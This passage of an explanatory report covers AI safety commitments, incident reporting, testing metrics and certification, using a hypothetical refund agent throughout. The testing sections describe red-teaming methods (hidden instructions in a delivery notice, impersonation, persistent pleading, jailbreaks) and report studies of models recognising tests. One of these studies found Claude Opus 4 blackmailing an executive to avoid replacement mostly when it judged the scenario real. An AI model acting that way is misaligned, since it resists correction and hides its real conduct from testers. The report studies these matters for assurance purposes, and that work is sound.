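In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks from their most capable models and at what level a risk would become intolerable.

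China's AI Industry Alliance published safety commitments in December 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed them and promised to run safety teams, test their models by trying to make them fail, and be more open about what the models can do. The commitments cover many of the same subjects as the American and Seoul commitments, which suggests that Chinese and American companies agree on what careful development involves despite the rivalry between their countries.

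In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. This is useful because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. But the members share this information confidentially, so a retailer or a small software company will hear of a problem only if a member chooses to pass it on.

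Marking AI-generated content also depends on cooperation. A *watermark* is a signal hidden in an image or recording, and *provenance metadata* is a record of origin attached to the file. Suppose a shopper claims a refund for torn boots and sends a picture from an image generator as proof. A mark would expose the fake if the generator added one, the shopper did not remove it and the retailer's software could read it. A missing mark would prove very little, because most genuine photographs have none and a cheat can choose a generator that adds none. A mandatory rule such as China's labelling standard reduces the number of such generators, but it does not bind developers elsewhere.

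### Whether companies kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators. On content marking, for example, they asked whether a company marked its audio, marked its images, offered a tool to recognise its own output and worked with others on a common technical framework. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, so leaks and press reports did not count.

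The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a security team has good reasons not to describe its defences. Some of the companies develop few models and have little to protect. The 17% is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not tell how well weights were protected, but it does little to show that they were easy to steal. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. They are also large companies that publish a lot, and membership probably earned them a few points, since four of the indicators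 concern information sharing.

The Seoul promises at least led companies to publish safety frameworks that outsiders can read. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, and they concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found that many of the promises are too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them.

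Stelling and colleagues graded written plans, while Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of action. Neither study measured how much harm the companies' systems caused, so a company could do well on both and still have a dangerous model.

### The Paris Call

The most recent joint promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signers as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of those companies, Sakana AI. The Canadian page describes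 the declaration as open to new endorsements, which probably explains the added countries but not the missing company.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call by 10 November, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google's absence matters to businesses that use AI agents because, according to Trout and colleagues, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together hold more than 80% of the market for foundation models that businesses build on.

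Developers' firmest promise is to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signers jointly agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.

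The declaration's language on incidents is weaker. The signers "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. The official texts also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among urgent needs, while the Canadian version does not.

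Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and open to public checking. The Paris Call makes some progress on roles by giving developers and governments separate duties. It would still be difficult to score because, although anyone will be able to see in a year whether the repository exists, nobody will be able to establish whether a company allowed outside testing every time it was "appropriate".

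If a developer keeps its promise to shut down a dangerous model, every agent built on that model stops too, which could include the retailer's. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and the retailer should check that its supplier has one too.

### How incident reporting works

If one retailer's agent falls for the false delivery notice, an incident report is meant to warn other retailers before the thief reaches them. Trout and colleagues recommend that the report include a short summary, the type of system and model, the harm, the estimated loss, the causes and any useful logs. Their list omits how much the company used the system, which an insurer would need to calculate an incident rate. Forty mistaken refunds would be one in a thousand if the agent handled 40,000 conversations, but one in a million if it handled 40 million. Trout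 and colleagues suggest elsewhere that model providers could supply usage figures to insurers, and a reporting scheme would have to match those figures to the incident reports.

Aviation provides the best-known example. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. A pilot who accidentally strays from an assigned altitude can report the error to NASA, which removes identifying details. In return, the pilot receives some protection from FAA penalties, though not for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. CSIS credits this exchange for the tens of thousands of reports that pilots and air traffic controllers submit each year, many of them about near misses that regulators would otherwise not see. Sending the reports to NASA also helps because NASA does not punish pilots.

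After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists and malpractice insurers set up the Closed Claims Project. It collects confidential files on resolved claims, when a frank account can no longer cause the doctor to lose the case. Researchers look for patterns in the files and use them to develop safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for anaesthetists who adopted these practices.

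According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Premiums also fell substantially, even though the average payment on a successful claim rose. How much the project contributed is unclear from these figures, because drugs and monitoring equipment improved over the same decades, and the share of severe claims can fall if patients bring more claims about minor injuries. Trout and colleagues say only that the project and similar insurer efforts are widely regarded as a major driver of the improvement.

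An AI version of the Closed Claims Project would face delays because lawsuits can take years to finish. By then, the retailer would probably be using a different model. Findings about the old model's errors would be out of date, but findings about people and procedures, such as how often employees approve refunds without reading them, could remain useful for much longer.

From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require developers of AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to report any "critical safety incident". Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has occurred, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.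 Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so injured people cannot sue under it.

The threshold for reporting an incident is very high. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a critical safety incident to include loss of control of a model that causes injury or death, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The Act limits that term to certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. If the refund agent invented a returns policy in all two million of its conversations, no one would have to report it.

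Other companies may also learn little from the incidents that do qualify. A report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description, so it may leave out the cause. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2029.

### A voluntary and a mandatory track

CSIS proposes combining the aviation and Illinois approaches. Companies could voluntarily report routine incidents to an anonymised database at NIST and would receive confidentiality and a *safe harbour* (protection from some legal consequences) in return. They would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. A new law would set the threshold and deadline for mandatory reporting and keep the reports out of lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests.

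According to CSIS, the voluntary track requires no legislation, which seems optimistic. The FAA can offer pilots protection because it is the body that penalises them, but NIST penalises nobody, so it cannot promise a retailer that a state attorney general or an angry customer won't take action against it. Without a new law, NIST could remove names from reports but offer very little safe harbour.

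CSIS also argues that AI incidents are less sensitive than cybersecurity incidents, because news that a system approved a fraudulent invoice helps attackers far less than news of an unpatched software flaw. This is true of ordinary mistakes, but a precise report of the delivery-notice trick would show other thieves how to repeat it. The database would have to withhold such details from the public until developers had found a defence.

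### Why companies keep incidents quiet

Some companies don't report their AI agents' failures because they haven't noticed them, and no reporting law can change that. Others notice but fear lawsuits or bad publicity. Insurers can make this worse. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information. After a cyberattack, the insurer's lawyers typically bring in the forensic investigators. If the investigators find that the company ignored a warning, the lawyers may prefer that they not write it down, because a written finding could later become evidence of negligence.

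Insurers also keep claims data to themselves because they hope to set prices more accurately than their competitors. In the United States, competition law does not stop them from pooling the data, but large cyber insurers did not form a joint organisation to do so until 2021. AIUC presumably has more to gain from pooling than an established insurer, because it is new and has few past claims of its own.

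Legal protection for incident reports would remove some of the obstacles to reporting. Suppose a retailer discovers that its AI agent has wrongly promised 4,000 shoppers a 90-day returns period. If no one could use the incident report in court, the retailer's lawyers would have less reason to object to filing it. The shoppers could still sue and ask for the original logs. A law that protected the logs as well might produce more reports, but it would make it harder for the misled shoppers to prove their claims.

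Protection alone does not give the retailer an incentive to report. Writing a report would still take staff time and mainly help competitors, and people in the trade might recognise a very large shoe retailer even without its name. A pilot who reports an error may escape a penalty, and an anaesthetist who adopted the recommended practices paid a lower premium. The retailer would need a comparable benefit, such as an insurance discount for sharing incidents.

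Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will ever share near misses that could damage their reputations if reporting is voluntary, and they want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. A legal duty to report probably works best for events that are hard to hide, such as a death. In less obvious cases, the company judges whether an incident is serious enough to report, and it has a strong incentive to decide against reporting.

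Employees could fill part of this gap. In aviation, pilots and controllers, rather than airlines, report the mistakes they make or see. Trout and colleagues suggest that a NIST database accept reports from individual employees as well as from companies. The Illinois Act will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to employees who use it. The employee who reviews the retailer's refunds may well notice the 90-day promise first, and has less to lose than the retailer from reporting it, as long as the retailer cannot identify who made the report.

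## How trustworthiness is tested

By the time an employee notices the 90-day promise, shoppers have already relied on it. Testers try to find such faults before customers do and to estimate how common they are. Trustworthiness can't be measured directly, so they count something they treat as a sign of the property they care about, though every such measure is incomplete.

### Turning properties into numbers

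The simplest measure of reliability is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly on the first attempt. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of refund requests correctly. One always fails on a particular kind of request, such as orders paid with two cards, and never on anything else. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any request. Testers can tell them apart with a measure called pass^k, which runs each task *k* times and gives credit only if every attempt succeeds. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, its expected score on that task is *p*<sup>k</sup>. Over five attempts, the first agent still scores 90%, while the second scores 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%.

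Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, uses this stricter score for one of its data-analysis tests. The retailer would probably prefer the agent with the predictable fault, because it could send all two-card orders to an employee. Neither score reflects the cost of a failure, so a $5 overpayment counts as much as a $500 one. Trout and colleagues report that models' consistency and robustness are improving more slowly than their capabilities, so companies can give agents bigger tasks before the agents are dependable enough to do them.

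A robust agent makes the same decision when a request changes in ways that shouldn't matter. A tester might add typing errors to 500 refund requests, reorder their sentences and check whether the agent's decisions change. The score is the share of decisions that stay the same, so 460 unchanged decisions give 92%. But an agent that refuses every refund would score 100%. AA-Symmetry, a test in Artificial Analysis' index of decision-making models, makes the score harder to inflate this way by also negating the question. A model contradicts itself if it answers yes both when asked whether a shopper is entitled to a refund and when asked whether she is not entitled to one. A model can still pass if its answers are consistent but wrong.

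For privacy, the best-known measure comes from differential privacy, the noise-adding technique that CAICT recommended in 2021. It is a number called epsilon (ε), which limits how much one person's record can affect what a system produces:

P(result with the record) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(result without the record)

The same limit applies in the other direction. With an ε of 0.1, including a shopper's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. With an ε of 5, it could make a result up to 148 times as likely, which is very little protection. A developer has to build this guarantee into the training process, because a tester cannot determine ε just by inspecting a finished model. The guarantee also covers only training data. If the refund agent gives one customer's address to another, the address probably came from the live order system, which the guarantee does not cover.

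A common measure of explainability is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which an explanation correctly predicts the system's decision. Suppose the software company explains that its agent refuses refunds when goods are worn or more than 30 days old. A tester applies that rule to 1,000 requests and it matches the agent's decision in 940, so fidelity is 94%. The figure doesn't show whether shoppers understand the explanation, or whether the rule is the agent's real reason. If the agent actually refuses refunds because messages are angry, and people who return goods late write angrier messages, the rule could still score well.

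### Two fairness measures that conflict

Suppose the retailer's agent receives 1,000 refund requests in English and 1,000 in Spanish. Of the English-speaking shoppers, 600 are entitled to a refund. Only 400 of the Spanish-speaking shoppers are, because the retailer never translated its returns policy, so more of them ask too late.

One measure, *demographic parity*, compares approval rates:

P(approved | English) − P(approved | Spanish)

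One fairness measure, the *parity gap*, is the difference between the shares of requests an agent approves in two groups, and is ideally zero. Another, *equalised odds*, compares errors. It requires the agent to approve the same share of entitled shoppers in both groups, and the same share of shoppers who are not entitled. If 60% of requests in English and 40% of those in Spanish came from entitled shoppers, an agent that made no mistakes would satisfy equalised odds but have a parity gap of 20 percentage points.

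No useful agent can satisfy both equalised odds and equal approval rates. Let *t* be the share of entitled shoppers that the agent approves and *f* the share of other shoppers that it approves. Equalised odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same for both groups, so the approval rates are 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* for English and 0.4*t* + 0.6*f* for Spanish. These are equal only if *t* equals *f*, meaning the agent approves people who are owed money no more often than people who are not. The same conflict arises whenever the share of shoppers who are entitled differs between the two groups.

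The best measure therefore depends on what the retailer wants to know. Equalised odds is better for judging the software company, since it shows whether the agent applies the policy equally well in both languages. But it measures decisions against the existing policy, so it cannot reveal that the retailer forgot to translate the policy. The gap in approval rates could prompt someone to investigate.

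### How far models differ on one measure

The results of a hallucination test can depend heavily on how it defines hallucination. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), of Artificial Analysis, designed the test *AA-Omniscience* because many existing tests reward guessing. When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that guesses will outscore one that admits it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. The current version asks 3,000 factual questions on subjects including law, health, business and software.

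Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as follows:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it does not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A few weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

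A rate of 59% does not mean that a model gets most questions wrong, though a buyer could easily read it that way. Calculating wrong answers as a share of all questions makes the difference clear. The figures marked "about" are derived from a net score that Artificial Analysis also publishes, which is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
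|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B. Gemini 4 Argon rarely gives a wrong answer, but it answers only about half the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to guess at.

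The rate can also differ sharply between models from the same developer. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A software company could therefore change how often its agent guesses just by switching the model behind it.

The test gives models no search tools or documents, whereas the refund agent can read the retailer's policy. The rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often the agent will misstate the 30-day limit. It is more useful as a warning about questions the policy does not cover, such as whether someone can return boots a relative bought abroad.

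### Four kinds of test

A *benchmark* gives every model the same tasks so anyone can compare the scores. Trout and colleagues call benchmarks blunt instruments, more useful for initial sorting and following trends than for judging a particular deployment. Some come fairly close to the refund agent's work. AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, has 657 private tasks in simulated business software, including customer support. Software checks the final state of each system against objectives the model should achieve and guardrails it must not break. A model that breaks one guardrail scores zero for that task, so an agent would get no credit for paying the right shopper if it also altered someone else's order.

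The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. In GDP.pdf, a benchmark on long professional documents, a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every one of about 13 criteria. GPT-6 Astra led in September with 33%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If the criteria were independent of each other, a model with that score would meet each one about 92% of the time, so the same work could be reported with either figure.

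A *performance evaluation* tests one system under the conditions it will normally face. For the refund agent, testers would use the retailer's real policy and the agent's real tools, and simulate shoppers based on past conversations. Trout and colleagues suggest measuring hallucinations on typical tasks, the reliability of tool use, and whether performance declines during long conversations. The test can also reveal wrongful refusals, which the retailer struggles to see in live use. Testers decide in advance which simulated shoppers are owed money, so they can count how many of those the agent refuses.

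In *red teaming*, testers try to make the system fail. They might hide instructions in a delivery notice, impersonate a manager, or plead with the agent for an hour. Trout and colleagues recommend long exchanges, because a model that refuses a request at first often complies by the tenth attempt. Red teaming is good at finding the worst outcome, such as a thief getting past the $100 cap, but it doesn't produce a failure rate for ordinary use. If experts break the agent in 12 of 200 attempts, the retailer knows that an attack is possible, but not how many thieves will try it.

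*Chaos testing* means planting a fault and watching whether it spreads. Netflix, Amazon and Google developed the practice for ordinary software. Suppose the refund agent is made up of three agents. The first reads the warehouse records, the second decides on the refund and the third writes to the shopper. Testers could make the first agent report that a pair of boots has arrived when it has not. In a well-built system, the second agent would find no delivery scan and refer the case to an employee. If it paid the refund instead, the fault would have spread, and the third agent would send the shopper a confirmation. Testers should also switch off the software that enforces the cap, to see whether payments stop or continue without a limit.

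The retailer can look up benchmark scores for free. It needs the software company's cooperation for the other three kinds, and the quality of the results depends on how much access the company gives. Testers who can read the agent's logs and instructions will find faults they would miss by only chatting with it, but wider access also creates a security risk.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers run 1,000 independent conversations with the refund agent and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so three failures in 1,000 is the 95% upper bound, the highest rate reasonably compatible with finding no failures. Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure.

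At two million conversations a year, a failure rate of three in 1,000 would mean 6,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, but the test cannot show this. An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 conversations on average, as in the original example, has a 37% chance of completing such a test without a mistake.

Testers would need about 15,000 conversations without a failure to show that the agent makes at most one mistake in 5,000. If they allow one failure, they need about 24,000, because the upper bound is then roughly 4.7/*n*. A demanding test can also reject good agents. An agent that makes one mistake in 5,000 conversations on average would complete 15,000 without a failure only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it could make only about one mistake in 67,000. A supplier that wants a certificate with a strict limit has to build an agent considerably better than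 the limit or pay for a longer test.

These calculations assume that the conversations are independent, which is often untrue. Testers commonly write a few scripts and have a model reword them. If 1,000 conversations come from 50 scripts with 20 versions each, an agent that handles one version well will probably handle the other 19 well too. The number of tests that effectively count is:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

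Here *m* is the number of versions per script and *r* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 conversations give about as much information as 95 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%, or about 63,000 failures a year. Writing more scripts would help the testers much more than writing more versions of each.

Testers also have to decide whether each conversation was a failure. Reading 15,000 conversations at three minutes each would take an employee 750 hours, so they increasingly let another AI model do the grading. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models from different developers in some of its tests, to reduce any bias a model has towards answers from its own family. If a grader misses one failure in five and finds none in 1,000 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.75 in 1,000, or 7,500 failures a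 year. If it also wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, it will raise about ten false alarms for each real failure at the original failure rate. A person can check those 11 cases in half an hour, but won't see the failures that the grader missed.

Even a large and well-graded test applies only to conversations like those in it. If shoppers return Christmas presents without a receipt in January, and the test included no such returns, the bound does not apply to January's conversations. It also doesn't apply to thieves, who search for wording that tricks the model, or to later versions of the model.

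### Programmes in China and Singapore, and an industry benchmark

When CAICT launched its Trustworthy AI Evaluation programme in 2021, MacroPolo hoped it would give developers a common score to improve on in robustness and explainability, as the ImageNet contest had in computer vision. CAICT now runs several kinds of assessment. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the ChinAI newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, describes an invitation for companies to register for the year's first batch of safety and security assessments.

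Another of CAICT's evaluations grades AI platforms for service maturity. *联通“元景MaaS平台”获“先进级”认证* (Cui, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports a March 2026 result for a platform on which the telephone company China Unicom's customers build and run AI models. CAICT and a partner laboratory tested the platform, which reached the highest grade, "advanced". The evaluation covered six areas: data development, model management, training, operation of models, application development and service management. The article adds that the grade confirms the platform's safety, but safety was not one of the six areas. A retailer could reasonably take the certificate as evidence of a capable supplier, but the grade does not measure how often an agent built on the platform makes mistakes.

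Singapore's programme, AI Verify, began in 2022 as a toolkit that companies run on their own systems. It combines questions about a company's processes, organised under 11 principles, with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other principles, such as accountability and human oversight, companies provide documents as evidence, since software can hardly measure them. AI Verify sets no pass mark and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. Its original technical tests suited systems that sort or score cases, such as a model that approves loans, but not chatbots. In 2024 Singapore added Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for language models.

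Singapore's assurance pilot, launched in February 2025, comes closer to what the retailer needs. It paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms to test finished applications, in fields such as healthcare and finance, rather than the underlying models. The AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, published that May, found that participants had to work out which risks mattered in each setting and usually had to create their own test data, because suitable data rarely existed. It also advised testers to examine intermediate steps as well as final answers, and to use AI graders only with care and human checking.

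The pilot's lessons are about method, and it did not produce a ranking or an average failure rate. Its participants were volunteers, who are probably more careful than most companies. The advice on intermediate steps is especially useful for the refund agent, which might correctly refuse a refund after looking up the wrong order. A tester who reads only the final answer would mark that as a success.

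The industry consortium MLCommons uses one test, AILuminate, to evaluate many chatbots. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, privacy violations and unqualified specialist advice. It has 24,000 prompts, and MLCommons keeps half of them hidden for official testing. A group of AI graders judges whether each response breaks the rules for its hazard.

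The five grades run from poor to excellent. A system is "excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses break the rules. The other four grades depend on how the system compares with a reference, which MLCommons built from the two safest small open models it could find. "Good" means roughly as many violations as the reference, and "poor" means more than three times as many. In the first results, no system was excellent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very good, GPT-4o was good and the open research model OLMo was poor. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the results are now mainly useful for showing how the scale works.

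A relative scale spares MLCommons from deciding how many dangerous answers are acceptable, but a buyer learns only how a chatbot compares with two small models. Unlike China's content-security tests, AILuminate also does not penalize unnecessary refusals, so a chatbot that refused everything would be rated excellent.

The main AILuminate test uses single prompts that don't try to trick the model. In October 2025 MLCommons released an early version of a second test that adds *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. With the jailbreaks added, the safety scores of 39 text models fell by an average of about 20 percentage points. A grade based on ordinary prompts is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user can extract, which is a good reason to report performance evaluations and red teaming results separately.

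### Does a test measure what its name promises?

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property it claims to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks had vague or disputed definitions of what they were testing, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. For the rest, readers often cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. On a 1,000-question test where two models each score about 80%, chance alone can produce a three-point gap.

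*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track a model's general ability, so a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The refund agent could score higher on a "trustworthiness" benchmark because its model has become better at reading long questions, yet be just as likely to invent a returns policy.

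### Questions that models have already seen

Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which may include published test questions and their answers. To check for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems to match a popular public test (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, a sign that they had partly learned the old test. The strongest models showed little or no drop.

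Leaked questions don't affect every test equally. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its AA-Omniscience questions and keeps the rest private. In October 2026, it compared 86 models' scores on the two sets and found that they averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If the models had memorised those questions, they should have scored higher on them. This is good evidence that leaked questions were not inflating scores on that benchmark at the time, though the comparison would need repeating as new models come out.

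Companies that test AI models are increasingly keeping their questions private. In October, more than half of Artificial Analysis' main index came from private datasets for the first time. Private questions are harder for models to learn in advance, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. They are also not completely secret, because testers usually have to send them to the developer's servers to get answers.

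Developers can gain an advantage without seeing any questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. If 27 versions are equally good and a company publishes only the best result, luck alone will raise the published score by about two standard errors. The software company could do the same with the refund agent by testing several configurations and showing the retailer only the best report, so the retailer should ask how many tests the company ran.

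### Models that behave differently under test

A test is a poor guide to normal use if the model can recognise it and behaves differently as a result. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Today's models are considerably more capable than those in the study.

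Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put models in an invented company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so some of the gap may have another cause. The scenario was also extreme, and a refund agent has little reason to behave better for testers than for shoppers.

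Still, making tests realistic is an easy precaution. Invented customers called "Test User" with order number 12345 are easy to recognise as tests. Testers can instead replay real conversations with the personal details changed, keep the agent's normal instructions and tools, and compare the failure rate with that of a sample from live operation. A large difference would show that the test is unrealistic, whether or not the model has recognised it as a test.

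### From the model to the product

Most published scores describe a foundation model, but the retailer buys a product built on one. Trout and colleagues point out that two systems using the same model can fail in radically different ways, depending on their safeguards, their instructions and how they look up information. One refund agent might quote the returns policy from a database, while another built on the same model relies on a summary a programmer wrote a year ago. Both would have the same hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, because it tests the model and not the products.

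Language models can also do worse when people use them than when they are tested alone. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide where to seek help. Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever methods they liked. Some participants left out important symptoms when using the models, and others did not take up a correct suggestion.

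A simulated shopper who gives the order number, the purchase date and the condition of the boots in one message makes the refund agent's job similarly easy. A real shopper may write "these don't fit, what now?" and mention two messages later that she has lost the box. In the medical study, results with simulated patients did not reliably predict how real people would fare. The retailer would do well to have a few hundred real shoppers try to return something before it trusts a failure rate from 15,000 simulated conversations.

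## Audits, certificates and licensed verifiers

The software company could test its agent on real shoppers and still convince nobody, because it chose the sample, ran the test and wrote the report. An outside auditor has less reason to flatter the result. The American digital-rights group CDT argues in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that internal reviewers lack. But an outsider can use a poor test as easily as the developer can, and CDT warns that assessing AI systems well is still an unsolved problem.

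### A certification from start to finish

Suppose the software company wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI. It hires a certification body, and together they agree on the *scope*, meaning the teams, sites and activities the certificate will cover. The company might include the team behind its question-answering chatbot and leave out the one behind the refund agent. The scope appears on the certificate, so a retailer who reads it can see that the refund agent's team isn't covered.

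The auditor starts by reviewing the company's documents, including its risk assessment, list of controls and internal audit results, to see whether the company is ready for the main audit. A company that has never done an internal audit will usually have to do one first.

In the main audit, the auditor interviews staff and compares their work with the documented procedures. If the company reviews large refunds on the retailer's behalf, the auditor might ask an employee to open yesterday's cases and explain each decision. At 110 cases a day, the company handles about 40,000 a year, so the auditor has to sample. If employees approved 5% of the cases without reading them, a sample of 30 would have a 21% chance of containing none of those cases. A sample of 60 would reduce that chance to about 5%.

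An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mostly checks that the company tests its agent and acts on the results. Unlike an AIUC-1 tester, the auditor seldom attacks the agent directly.

The auditor then sorts the problems by severity. A missing signature on a training record would be a minor nonconformity. If the $100 refund cap worked in the test system but someone had switched it off in the live system, that would probably be a major nonconformity. The company must correct the fault and find its cause, or the next update could switch the cap off again. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifying management systems, the certification body must confirm within six months that a major problem has been fixed, or repeat the main audit.

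Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller check at least once a year and a fuller one before renewal. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts one year.

### Who checks the certifier

The software company pays the certification body, which has an incentive to keep it as a customer. *Accreditation* is meant to limit the effects of this conflict of interest. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, examines the certifier's files, watches its auditors at work and can withdraw accreditation. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars a certifier from certifying a company's management system within two years of selling the company advice on that system.

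ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. It covers what auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. Without these rules, an expert in office security could approve a company's AI testing without understanding it. AWS obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so its certifier worked under the general rules for certification bodies.

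Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 shows that a firm can judge a management system, but not that it can measure, for example, how often an AI agent invents a returns policy. Such measurement is closer to the work of a testing laboratory and falls under other standards.

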